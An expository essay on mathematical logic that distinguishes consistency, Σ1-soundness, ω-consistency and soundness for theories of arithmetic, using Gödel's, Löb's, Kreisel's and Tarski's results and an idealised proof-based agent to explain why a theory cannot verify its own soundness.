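# Consistent but unsound reasoning: why an agent cannot find such errors by checking itself

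## Theories, proofs, truth and agents that act on what they prove

In logic, a set of beliefs is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and sound if everything that follows from it is true. Soundness implies consistency, because two contradictory sentences are never both true. A consistent set of beliefs can still be unsound, because false beliefs don't always lead to a contradiction. Logicians understand this difference best for beliefs about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), where "follows from" and "true" both have exact definitions. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which also concern arithmetic, limit what a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning.

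Suppose an agent is a computer program that draws conclusions from a fixed set of axioms and acts on them. A second program checks numbers one by one for a certain property and stops if it finds a number that has it. The agent has a proof from its axioms that this search will stop, so it waits for the result, but no such number exists. After a million steps, the agent can verify that the search has not stopped yet. This does not contradict "the search stops at some step", and neither will the same finding after a billion steps. The agent waits forever because its belief that the search will stop is false but never leads to a contradiction among its beliefs.

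### Theories and Peano arithmetic

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything that follows from them by logic. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) defines a proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. For the theories relevant here, a program can check a proof line by line without using the meanings of the formulas.

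The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, and for logical words such as "not", "if" and "for every number". The basic axioms state that zero is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. They also give the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for addition, and a similar pair for multiplication. All the other axioms are instances of induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and x + 1 has it whenever x does, then every number has it. PA includes one such axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms. Checking whether a given sentence is one of them is still a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out.

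Much of what PA proves depends on induction. Hetzl (2026), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, shows how little can be proved without it, using Robinson arithmetic (Q), a weak theory with the basic axioms but no induction. He adds two objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers. Each is its own successor, and the addition table has a + b = a but b + a = b. Every axiom of Q holds in this structure, so Q cannot prove that x + y always equals y + x. PA can prove it, and its induction axioms rule the structure out, since by induction no number is its own successor.

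A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers, which logicians call the standard model. Whether it is provable depends on the theory. Any sentence, even a false one, is provable in a theory that has it as an axiom.

### Programs that halt and programs that do not

Two kinds of sentence matter most in what follows. An eventually-claim (Σ1, in logicians' notation) states that some number passes a mechanical test. The typical example is "this program halts", which means that the program stops at step n for some number n. A never-claim (Π1) states that every number passes a mechanical test. For example, "this program never halts" means that the program is still running after n steps, for every n. Goldbach's statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is also a never-claim, because a program can test the even numbers in turn and stop at the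 first failure. The negation of an eventually-claim is a never-claim, and vice versa.

PA proves every true eventually-claim. If a program halts at step 5,000, we can run it and record the contents of its memory after each step. Checking that each line of this record follows from the one before requires only sums, products and comparisons of particular numbers, all of which the basic axioms settle. For instance, two applications of the second addition axiom and one of the first give 2 + 2 = 4. We can therefore rewrite the record as a proof in PA that the program halts. Hetzl proves the general result for Q, so it does not require induction. His proof starts from equations between particular numbers and builds up to statements about all numbers below a fixed bound, which reduce to finitely many cases.

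Never-claims have no such guarantee. No finite run shows that a program goes on forever. PA does prove many never-claims by induction, for example that a program counting 0, 2, 4 and so on will never reach an odd number. But no sound theory proves all the true ones, because such a theory would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Suppose some program H could always tell whether a given program halts. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. With a sound theory that proved every true never-claim, one could build H by running the program in question and listing the theory's proofs at the same time, until either the program stopped or a proof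 appeared that it never would.

### Proofs as numbers

Gödel's key step was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol of the language gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", so the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method encodes a whole proof as one very large number. Any encoding scheme will do if a machine can translate in both directions.

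Whether the number p codes a proof of the formula φ in a theory T is a mechanical question about numbers, and PA can express it. Prov(φ) is the sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". It is an eventually-claim, equivalent to the claim that a program that lists T's proofs and stops when it finds one of φ will halt. Con(T) is the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T", with 0 = 1 serving as the contradiction. It is a never-claim, because if T is consistent, a program that lists T's proofs and stops only at a proof of 0 = 1 will run forever.

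The waiting agent can therefore have a very short reason for its belief. Let the program beside it search for a contradiction in PA, and let the agent's axioms be those of PA plus the false assumption that PA is inconsistent; the agent then proves in one line that the search will stop. (PA is in fact consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved this in 1936 with a form of induction that reaches past the finite numbers and that PA itself cannot prove.)

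### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

Axioms that include a false statement about numbers can still be consistent. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory is consistent exactly when some structure satisfies all its axioms, and that structure need not be the ordinary numbers.

A nonstandard model is a structure that satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* gives the usual argument that such structures exist. The first step is to add a new name c to the language, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and the ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of them if c names a large enough number. So no proof reaches a contradiction, and some structure satisfies the original and new axioms together. The argument works even if the original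 axioms include every truth of arithmetic.

The ordinary numbers form a row that starts at 0 and runs endlessly to the right. The number c lies beyond all of them, in a row that includes c − 1, c − 2, c + 1 and c + 2 and runs endlessly in both directions without ever reaching the ordinary numbers. The number 2c lies in another row further out, and half of c (rounded, if c is odd) lies in another closer in. Between any two of these rows there is a third. In a countable nonstandard model, the rows beyond the ordinary numbers have the same order as the fractions.

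The waiting agent's axioms hold in a structure of this sort. The search does stop there, but at a step whose number is nonstandard, so the agent never reaches it by counting ordinary steps. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* makes the same point about proofs. The sentence Prov(φ) can hold in a structure because a nonstandard number passes the test for coding a proof of φ, although the "proof" has infinitely many steps and nobody could derive φ that way.

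### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Any consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has a sentence that it neither proves nor refutes. This is the modern form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel's example is a never-claim G, built so that T proves "G holds if and only if G is not provable in T". If T proved G, a program could check the proof, so T would also prove the true eventually-claim that G is provable. T would then prove not-G and contradict itself. So a consistent T does not prove G, which means that G is true. Gödel had to assume somewhat more than consistency to show that T does not refute G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough. Adding G to the axioms only produces a new theory with an undecided sentence of its own.

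The second theorem is that if T is consistent and includes PA, then T does not prove Con(T). Once numbers code proofs, PA can carry out the last paragraph's reasoning from "T is consistent" to "G is not provable". A proof of Con(T) in T would therefore give a proof of G. This ended a programme that David Hilbert had set out in the 1920s. He had hoped to write mathematics as a formal theory and then show, by elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, that the theory contained no contradiction. But if a theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory inside it cannot prove the larger theory's consistency either. In one respect the loss is smaller than it may look, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. As Schwarz observes in the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason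 to think it consistent.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 is less famous, but more useful for thinking about agents. Löb showed that T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only for those sentences φ that T itself proves. In symbols, if T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ. When φ is 0 = 1, which T refutes, the conditional is equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem then implies that T proves Con(T) only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is the second incompleteness theorem. *The Unprovability of Consistency* presents a proof of Löb's theorem that closely follows an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", with "provable" in place of "true".

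### The agent that acts on proofs

A proof-based agent acts when it finds a proof that an action is good. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an early design. The agent and the world are both computer programs, and the agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action A, the payoff is U", and then takes the action with the highest U it has found. The post's example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the contents of a box depend on the agent's choice. The world program pays 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. Both of these conditionals are easy to prove from the world's code, so the agent takes one box.

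Löb's theorem can lead an agent that acts on what it proves to choose the worse option. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), consider an agent that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let φ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0", and suppose the agent searches long enough to find a proof of φ if there is one. If φ is provable, the agent takes the five, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The agent's theory can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem it then proves φ, and the agent takes the five. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, but nothing in it is false, and the agent's theory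 may be sound. The fault lies in using the logician's "if" to compare options, which is a different defect from the waiting agent's false belief.

The same theorem can also help an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduces FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, mutual defection seems as coherent as mutual cooperation, since each program's choice depends on the other's. But if "both cooperate" were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate. Their theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that both cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

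An agent that acts on what it proves needs a consistent theory. Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that with an inconsistent one, the agent could prove that any action meets its goal. Agents that also build successors face further problems. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a design that lets an agent put off an important task forever.

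The proof-based agent is an idealisation. The LessWrong post's author calls the scheme "completely impractical" in the comments, and a search through all proofs would be too slow even for toy problems. Unlike a person or an AI system in actual use, the idealised agent has a list of axioms that anyone can inspect. It also never makes a mistake in applying its rules, so haste or bad arithmetic cannot explain a false belief.

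### What the word "sound" applies to

Philosophers call an argument sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and its premises are true. The argument "All primes are odd; 2 is a prime; therefore 2 is odd" is valid, meaning its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is not sound, because the first premise is false.

A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The rule that infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B" is sound, and so are the other standard rules of logic. Anything provable from a set of axioms with these rules holds in every structure where the axioms hold, a result known as the soundness theorem.

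Hetzl calls a theory of arithmetic sound if its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. The rules of inference preserve truth, so every sentence a sound theory proves is true. The waiting agent reasons by the same rules as any mathematician, and its argument that the search will stop is valid, but the argument is unsound because one axiom is false. A proof checker tests only whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so it accepts the false axiom just as it accepts x + 0 = x.

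## Consistency, Σ1-soundness, ω-consistency and soundness told apart

The waiting agent expects a search to stop that never will. Other consistent agents make errors that are harder to see, and logicians classify them using two properties that lie between consistency and soundness, Σ1-soundness and ω-consistency. The definitions below are for theories in the language of arithmetic that include at least Robinson arithmetic (Q) and therefore prove every true eventually-claim.

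A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is Σ1-sound if every eventually-claim it proves is true. It is ω-consistent if it never proves "some number lacks P" for a property P while also proving P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, with one theorem for each ordinary number. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers.

The Greek letter ω (omega) stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property P, it proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but also proves "some number lacks P". Such a theory can still be consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "some number lacks P" would require all of the infinitely many theorems P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and a proof has only finitely many lines.

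Σ1-soundness is also called 1-consistency, a name that comes from a definition that doesn't mention truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1-consistency is ω-consistency restricted to mechanical tests. A 1-consistent theory never proves that some number passes such a test while also proving, for each number, that it fails. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories*, show that the two definitions are equivalent for theories that include Q.

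Soundness implies ω-consistency, which implies Σ1-soundness, which implies consistency. To see why the first implication holds, suppose a sound theory proves that some number lacks P. Because the theory is sound, some number, say 12, does lack P. P(12) is then false, so the theory does not prove it.

For the second step, suppose a theory proves a false eventually-claim, "some number passes the test". Because the claim is false, every number fails the test. Each failure is the result of a finite computation, which the theory can reproduce as a proof. So the theory proves, for each number, that the number fails, and also proves that some number passes, which makes the theory ω-inconsistent.

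The third step is short. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and some of those are false eventually-claims.

### The theory PA + ¬Con(PA)

The waiting agent's theory, W, is PA + ¬Con(PA), where ¬ means "not". In *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, Lajevardi and Salehi (2023) give W as a well-known example of a theory that is consistent but not sound.

W is consistent if PA is. If W proved 0 = 1, then PA could derive a contradiction from ¬Con(PA), and so could prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA can prove Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent.

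PA is consistent, so W's extra axiom is false. Because that axiom is a Σ1 sentence, W is not Σ1-sound. Soundness and ω-consistency each imply Σ1-soundness, so W is neither sound nor ω-consistent.

W is ω-inconsistent because it has an axiom that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but also proves of each particular number that it does not code one. For example, factorising 90 in the coding scheme described earlier gives the formula 0 = 0, which is not a proof of 0 = 1. Most numbers decode to gibberish, and some decode to long, correct proofs of other sentences. Decoding any one number takes finitely many steps, and these can be written out as a proof in PA that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. W includes PA, so it proves all these theorems too. *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*, by Yan Sheng, notes that W proves there is an example but cannot exhibit one.

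These theorems also show why a structure that satisfies W must contain nonstandard numbers. In any such structure, some number b passes the test for coding a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. But for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on, W proves that the number does not code such a proof. The structure satisfies all these theorems, so b cannot be an ordinary number.

The same is true of the program beside the waiting agent, if at step n the program tests whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. W proves that this program halts, but for each n, W also proves that the program has not halted by step n.

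Programmers have written small searches of this kind. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists them as Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an unlimited tape and a fixed number of internal states. In February 2026 Matthew House produced a 372-state machine whose behaviour PA cannot settle. The machine uses axioms from a small set theory in which one can reconstruct PA. Another machine, which Vladimir Reshetnikov reduced to 215 states in October 2026, halts only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory. The first machine whose behaviour ZF could not settle, built by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson in 2016, had 7,910 states. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine runs forever, but neither ZF nor PA, which proves less than ZF, can prove that it does. In that case, adding the sentence "this 215-state machine halts" to PA gives another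 consistent theory with a false axiom.

A consistent agent can be wrong about more than whether a program halts. Isaacson (2026), in *Kripke on Gödel Incompleteness*, describes a "universal algorithm" due to Hugh Woodin, a single program that, for any finite list of numbers, outputs exactly that list when run in a suitable model of arithmetic. So PA together with "this program outputs just the number 7" is consistent, and so is PA together with "this program outputs 8, then 9". Two agents could each hold one of these beliefs without finding a contradiction in their own reasoning, though at least one of them is wrong.

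W also proves its own inconsistency. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Every proof in PA is also a proof in W, and PA can prove this, so W proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in W. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) describes an odd feature of some consistent theories, which W shares. Adding the true sentence Con(W) to W produces a contradiction, while adding the false sentence ¬Con(W) does not.

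### Why a consistent theory proves no false never-claim

All the false beliefs described so far are beliefs that something will happen at some point. None is a belief that something will never happen, because a consistent theory cannot prove a false claim of that kind if it proves every true claim that something will happen.

Suppose such a theory proves "every number passes the test", but some number, say 1,000, fails. A finite computation shows that 1,000 fails, and the theory can reproduce that computation as a proof. The theory then also proves that not every number passes, so it contradicts itself. Smith's *Back to Basics* states the slightly stronger result that any never-claim the theory does not refute is true, including those it leaves undecided as well as those it proves.

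The same argument does not work for eventually-claims. It relies on a false never-claim having a counterexample, a single number that one can check. No single number refutes a false eventually-claim, which is why the waiting agent's checks never refute its belief.

Goldbach's statement about sums of two primes is a never-claim, so if a consistent theory proves it, it is true. A consistent theory's proof of its negation would not guarantee that it is false. Yan Sheng passes on Robert Seely's observation that there is no logical contradiction in supposing that ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent and proves that some even number breaks Goldbach's statement, even though the statement is true.

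The waiting agent is therefore reliable about what programs will never do. If it proves that a program will never delete a file, the program never will, even if the proof uses the false axiom. It is also right about deadlines. Running the search for a million steps settles whether it stops by then, so a consistent theory proves that it does only if that is true. W proves that the search stops, but there is no ordinary number N for which W proves that it stops by step N. The same is true of any other search that the agent wrongly expects to stop.

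Salehi and Seraji express this more generally with two equivalences. A theory that includes Q is consistent exactly when it proves no false sentence of the kind that a finite check can settle. Consistency is therefore a weak form of soundness. The theory is Σ1-sound exactly when adding all the true never-claims as axioms causes no contradiction. If the theory proves a false eventually-claim, the negation of that claim is a true never-claim, and adding it causes a contradiction. Conversely, if adding the true never-claims causes a contradiction, the contradiction uses only finitely many of them, which one can combine into a single true never-claim. The theory then proves the negation of that claim, which is a false eventually-claim.

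Adding a single true sentence, Con(PA), makes W inconsistent, so the waiting agent's beliefs would contradict each other as soon as it accepted Con(PA) from someone else. The agent will not derive Con(PA) by its own reasoning, because W is consistent and has the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom.

### Sentences with more quantifiers

W is consistent but not Σ1-sound, so the two properties differ. Separating the other properties requires sentences more complex than eventually-claims and never-claims. Logicians rank sentences by the number of alternating blocks of "some number" and "every number" at the front. The rank is Σ if the sentence starts with "some" and Π if it starts with "every", with the number of blocks as a subscript. The examples here concern a program that prints numbers as it runs.

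| Rank | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some x | The program prints 7 at some step. |
| Π1 | every x | The program never prints 7. |
| Σ2 | some x, every y | After some step, the program prints nothing more. |
| Π2 | every x, some y | After every step, the program prints something later on. |
| Σ3 | some x, every y, some z | There is a number that the program prints infinitely often. |
| Π3 | every x, some y, every z | There is no number that the program prints infinitely often. |

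A theory is Σ2-sound if every Σ2 sentence it proves is true, and likewise for the other ranks. A theory that is sound for one Σ rank is also sound for the Π rank one higher. Suppose, for example, that a Σ1-sound theory proves the Π2 sentence in the table. Then for each step it proves that the program prints something later. Each of these is an eventually-claim, so each is true. The Π2 sentence is the statement that they are all true, so it is true as well. The result about never-claims is the lowest case of this rule, because consistency gives soundness for claims that a finite check can settle.

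### A theory that is Σ1-sound but ω-inconsistent

A theory can be ω-inconsistent even if every program it proves will halt does halt. The standard example is IΣ1 + ¬A. Here IΣ1 is Q together with induction for Σ1 properties only, such as "this program halts on input x", and A is a single instance of induction. Adding A to IΣ1 gives the stronger theory IΣ2, which also has induction for Σ2 properties. This one instance is enough even though IΣ2 has infinitely many induction axioms.

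The axiom A is induction for some property P. Denying A means asserting that 0 has P, that x + 1 has P whenever x does, and that some number lacks P. From the first two parts, the theory proves P(0), P(1), P(2), and so on for every ordinary number. Because it also asserts that some number lacks P, it is ω-inconsistent. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, uses negated induction as a natural example of ω-inconsistency.

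Showing that IΣ1 + ¬A is Σ1-sound takes more work. Suppose it proved a false eventually-claim, and let N be the negation of that claim, which is a true never-claim. Since IΣ1 + ¬A proves not-N, IΣ1 + N proves A, and therefore everything that IΣ2 proves. IΣ2 proves that every eventually-claim provable in IΣ1 is true. IΣ1 + N can therefore prove its own consistency by the following argument. If IΣ1 + N were inconsistent, IΣ1 would prove not-N, which is an eventually-claim and so would be true, contradicting N. Gödel's second theorem applies even to theories as weak as IΣ1, as Smith shows, so IΣ1 + N must be inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. But all its axioms are true, so it is consistent. This contradiction shows that IΣ1 + ¬A proves no false eventually-claim.

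An agent with these axioms would never wait for an endless search to finish. It falsely believes that some number lacks the property P, but P is so complex that no program can determine, for each number, whether the number has it.

Such examples don't depend on weak induction, even though this theory contradicts PA and Salehi shows that every ω-consistent theory is consistent with PA. For every rank Σm, Salehi also constructs a theory that extends PA and is Σm-sound but ω-inconsistent. The construction starts with a true sentence "every number has P", where P is a Σm property, that PA cannot prove even with all true Πm sentences added as axioms. Salehi then adds to PA the negation of this sentence, along with P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on as separate axioms. These axioms make the new theory ω-inconsistent, but it is still Σm-sound because it stays consistent when all true Πm sentences are added.

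### Kreisel's sentence

The remaining question is whether every ω-consistent theory is sound. Georg Kreisel answered it in 1955, in a review of a paper by Leon Henkin for *Mathematical Reviews*. For a theory T, such as PA, he used a sentence κ (kappa) stating that T + κ is ω-inconsistent.

Gödel's numbering makes this kind of self-reference possible. To construct a sentence that attributes a feature F to itself, let D(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x has F". Like every formula, D has a code number, d. Putting d into D gives the sentence D(d), which attributes F to the result of putting d into formula number d. Since formula number d is D, that result is D(d) itself. This construction gives Gödel's G when F is unprovability, and κ when F is ω-inconsistency with PA.

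*Gödel Incompleteness Theorems*, a set of solutions to course exercises from the University of Oxford, gives a short version of the argument. The sentence κ states that PA + κ is ω-inconsistent. Suppose κ is true. Then all the axioms of PA + κ are true, so the theory is sound and therefore ω-consistent, which contradicts κ. PA + κ must therefore be ω-consistent, with κ as a false axiom.

Salehi proves the same for any ω-consistent theory T that a program can list, whether or not T is sound. Salehi also shows that PA proves κ equivalent to the plainer sentence "T is ω-inconsistent". Kreisel's theory therefore resembles W. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound, and adding "PA is ω-inconsistent" gives one that is ω-consistent but unsound.

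### How much truth ω-consistency guarantees

Kreisel's κ is a Σ3 sentence. It states that there is a property for which PA + κ proves that some number lacks it, and also proves, for every number, that this number has it. An ω-consistent theory can therefore prove a false Σ3 sentence. Salehi shows that such a theory cannot prove a false Π3 sentence or a false sentence of lower rank.

The proof that an ω-consistent theory is Π3-sound has two parts. The Oxford solutions contain the first part, which shows that the theory is Σ2-sound. Suppose the theory proves that a program prints nothing more after some step, and suppose this is false. Then for each step, it is true that the program prints something later. Each of these truths is a Σ1 statement, so the theory proves it. But the theory also proves that there is a step after which the program prints nothing, so it is ω-inconsistent. The second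 part uses the rule that soundness for a Σ rank extends to the next Π rank, here from Σ2 to Π3.

Salehi's own proof takes a different approach and also shows that adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory always preserves ω-consistency. Adding a true Π3 sentence can destroy it. For example, PA + κ is ω-consistent and ¬κ is a true Π3 sentence, but adding ¬κ to PA + κ gives a contradiction.

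ω-consistency also behaves badly when an agent extends its beliefs without end. Suppose an idealised agent starts from PA + κ and goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. At each one it adds either the sentence or its negation, choosing whichever keeps its beliefs ω-consistent. Salehi shows that at least one of the two always will. (No program could make all these choices, because testing for ω-consistency is too hard.) Every stage of this process is ω-consistent, but the full collection of beliefs is not.

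The reason is that an ω-consistent collection that settles every sentence contains only truths. If it contains "some number has P", it cannot also contain the negations of P(0), P(1), P(2) and all the rest, so it contains P(n) for some n. Induction on rank, starting from sentences that a finite check can settle, then shows that every sentence in the collection is true. But this agent's beliefs include κ, which is false. Plain consistency cannot fail in this way, because a contradiction uses only finitely many beliefs and would already have appeared at some stage.

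### Gödel's assumption and Rosser's sentence

ω-consistency was the extra assumption with which Gödel showed that a theory does not refute G. Suppose a consistent theory does refute it. Since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, the theory then proves that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and the theory can check this for each number in turn. This makes it ω-inconsistent, but it need not make it inconsistent.

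W is an example of this gap. It proves that W is inconsistent, and therefore that W proves every sentence, including its own version of G. So W refutes its version of G, even though W is consistent and that sentence is true.

Gödel assumed soundness in the informal introduction to his paper, then announced that he would replace it with a "purely formal and much weaker" assumption, ω-consistency. Lajevardi and Salehi point out that this made the proof acceptable to more mathematicians, because it avoided the notion of truth. Gödel showed in detail that ω-consistency is stronger than consistency. According to Salehi, he never explained why it is much weaker than soundness, and Kreisel's review seems to contain the first printed proof of this. At the end of the paper, Gödel remarked that an even weaker assumption is enough, namely that the theory is consistent with its own consistency sentence.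 W fails this condition.

The informal argument in Gödel's introduction also relies on soundness. Gödel reasoned that G is true because it expresses its own unprovability and is indeed unprovable. Lajevardi and Salehi show that this form of argument is invalid. A sentence expresses its own unprovability, in this sense, if the theory proves the sentence equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable, and an unsound theory can prove false equivalences. For example, W refutes both 0 = 1 and "0 = 1 is not provable in W", so it proves the two equivalent. The sentence 0 = 1 therefore expresses its own unprovability in W and is indeed unprovable in W, but it is false. Lajevardi and Salehi prove that a theory is sound exactly when all sentences that express their own unprovability in it are true. The problem does not affect Gödel's own G, because G is a never-claim, and his technical proof does not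 use the informal argument.

Rosser's sentence R, which made the extra assumption unnecessary, states that for every proof of R there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code number. Suppose a consistent theory proves R, by a proof with code m. Because the theory is consistent, it has no proof of not-R, and it can prove that none of the finitely many numbers below m codes one. So it proves that R has a proof without any smaller proof of not-R. This is equivalent to not-R, so the theory proves both R and not-R and is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

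Now suppose that the theory proves not-R, by a proof with code m. It also proves that no number up to m codes a proof of R. It can therefore prove that any proof of R has a code larger than m, and so that not-R has a proof with a smaller code. That is what R states, so the theory again proves both R and not-R. Both halves of Rosser's argument use only searches up to m, and a consistent theory proves nothing false about such bounded searches. Gödel's argument ran into trouble because it used an unbounded search. Even W leaves its own version of R undecided.

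Rosser's proof of the incompleteness theorem does not need ω-consistency, and even Gödel's original argument needs only Σ1-soundness. In a 1985 remark that Salehi quotes, the logician Craig Smoryński wrote of ω-consistency, "I find this notion to be pointless", though he admitted that many proof theorists took it seriously. Salehi agrees that logicians could do without it, but objects to Smoryński calling it semantic, since it is defined only in terms of proofs. For an agent that predicts what programs will do, Smoryński's complaint seems fair. Σ1-soundness already guarantees that every program the agent proves will halt does halt. ω-consistency also guarantees that certain more complex sentences the agent proves are true, but this guarantee does not extend to Σ3 sentences. An ω-consistent agent can still prove that a program prints some number infinitely often when the program prints no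 number infinitely often.

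## Why a theory cannot check its own soundness

An agent that acts on its theorems has good reason to check whether its theory is sound, or at least Σ1-sound. It could ask other people or compare its predictions with what happens. An internal check, by contrast, uses only the agent's own premises, inferences and outputs. Such a check is useful only if it gives different results for a sound theory, such as PA, and an unsound one, such as the waiting agent's theory W.

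### Searching for a contradiction

The simplest check is to list the theory's theorems and look for a sentence and its negation. The search finds such a pair only if the theory is inconsistent, so PA and W both pass. But W proves that W is inconsistent, so the waiting agent would assume that the search has not reached the contradiction yet. It would then be waiting for this search as well as its original one, and neither will ever stop.

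The logician Harvey Friedman raised the underlying difficulty in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC* (2009), a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. He points out that everyone knows what would show ZFC to be inconsistent, namely a proof of 1 = 0 in ZFC. He then asks what would show that ZFC proves something false about numbers. If the false theorem is an eventually-claim, no finite calculation refutes it.

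### Proving one's own consistency

By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of sufficient strength can prove that it is free of contradictions, so an agent cannot use such a proof in place of a search for contradictions. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language that verifies proofs line by line. Their version assumes that the theory is consistent, includes IΣ1 and has axioms that can be listed mechanically. It does not assume any kind of soundness, although their version of the first theorem assumes Σ1-soundness.

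PA therefore does not prove Con(PA), and W does not prove Con(W). A theory of this strength proves its own consistency exactly when it is inconsistent, so an agent that tries to prove its own consistency and fails learns nothing about its soundness.

### Stating soundness in one sentence

A theory can express its own consistency but not its own soundness. A sentence meaning "every sentence this theory proves is true" would need a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the code numbers of true sentences, and in the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic has no such formula. If it did, the construction that gave Gödel's G and Kreisel's κ would also give a sentence L that is true exactly when True does not hold of L's code number. But True holds of that number exactly when L is true, so L would be true exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction.

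Tarski's theorem concerns the language and does not depend on which axioms the agent has. ZFC, whose language is richer than that of arithmetic, can define truth for arithmetic and prove that PA is sound, but it cannot define truth for its own language.

Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. For each rank Σn, there is a formula that holds of exactly the true Σn sentences. A theory's soundness for any fixed rank, such as Σ1, is therefore a single sentence of arithmetic. The lowest useful case is "every never-claim that T proves is true". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) notes that even a weak theory of arithmetic proves this equivalent to Con(T). This formalizes the earlier argument that a consistent theory proves no false never-claim. It also means that a consistent T cannot prove this case of its own soundness. Soundness for any other rank also implies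 Con(T), because 0 = 1 belongs to every rank, so a consistent T cannot prove that either.

### Löb's theorem against self-endorsement

A theory can avoid a truth predicate by asserting φ itself instead of "φ is true". The reflection principle for T consists of the sentences Prov(φ) → φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic. For example, one of them is "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Together, these sentences are the closest arithmetic can get to expressing that whatever T proves is true.

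By Löb's theorem, T proves Prov(φ) → φ only when it already proves φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the derivation line by line and shows that it needs a self-referring sentence and three facts about provability, which hold for any theory that includes PA. First, if T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. Second, T proves that if A and "if A then B" are both provable, then B is provable. Third, T proves that if a sentence is provable, then the fact that it is provable is itself provable.

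1. Gödel's construction gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".
2. T can reason as follows. If ψ is provable, then so is "if ψ is provable, then φ". It is also provable that ψ is provable. From these two, φ is provable. So T proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
3. By assumption T proves Prov(φ) → φ, so it also proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
4. The sentence Prov(ψ) → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
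5. T therefore proves Prov(ψ), and by step 3 it proves φ.

If T proved every instance of the reflection principle, it would prove every sentence φ, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory can prove only the instances in which φ is already one of its theorems, and these don't help it check its soundness. For example, once W has proved that its search stops, it trivially proves "if W proves that the search stops, then the search stops".

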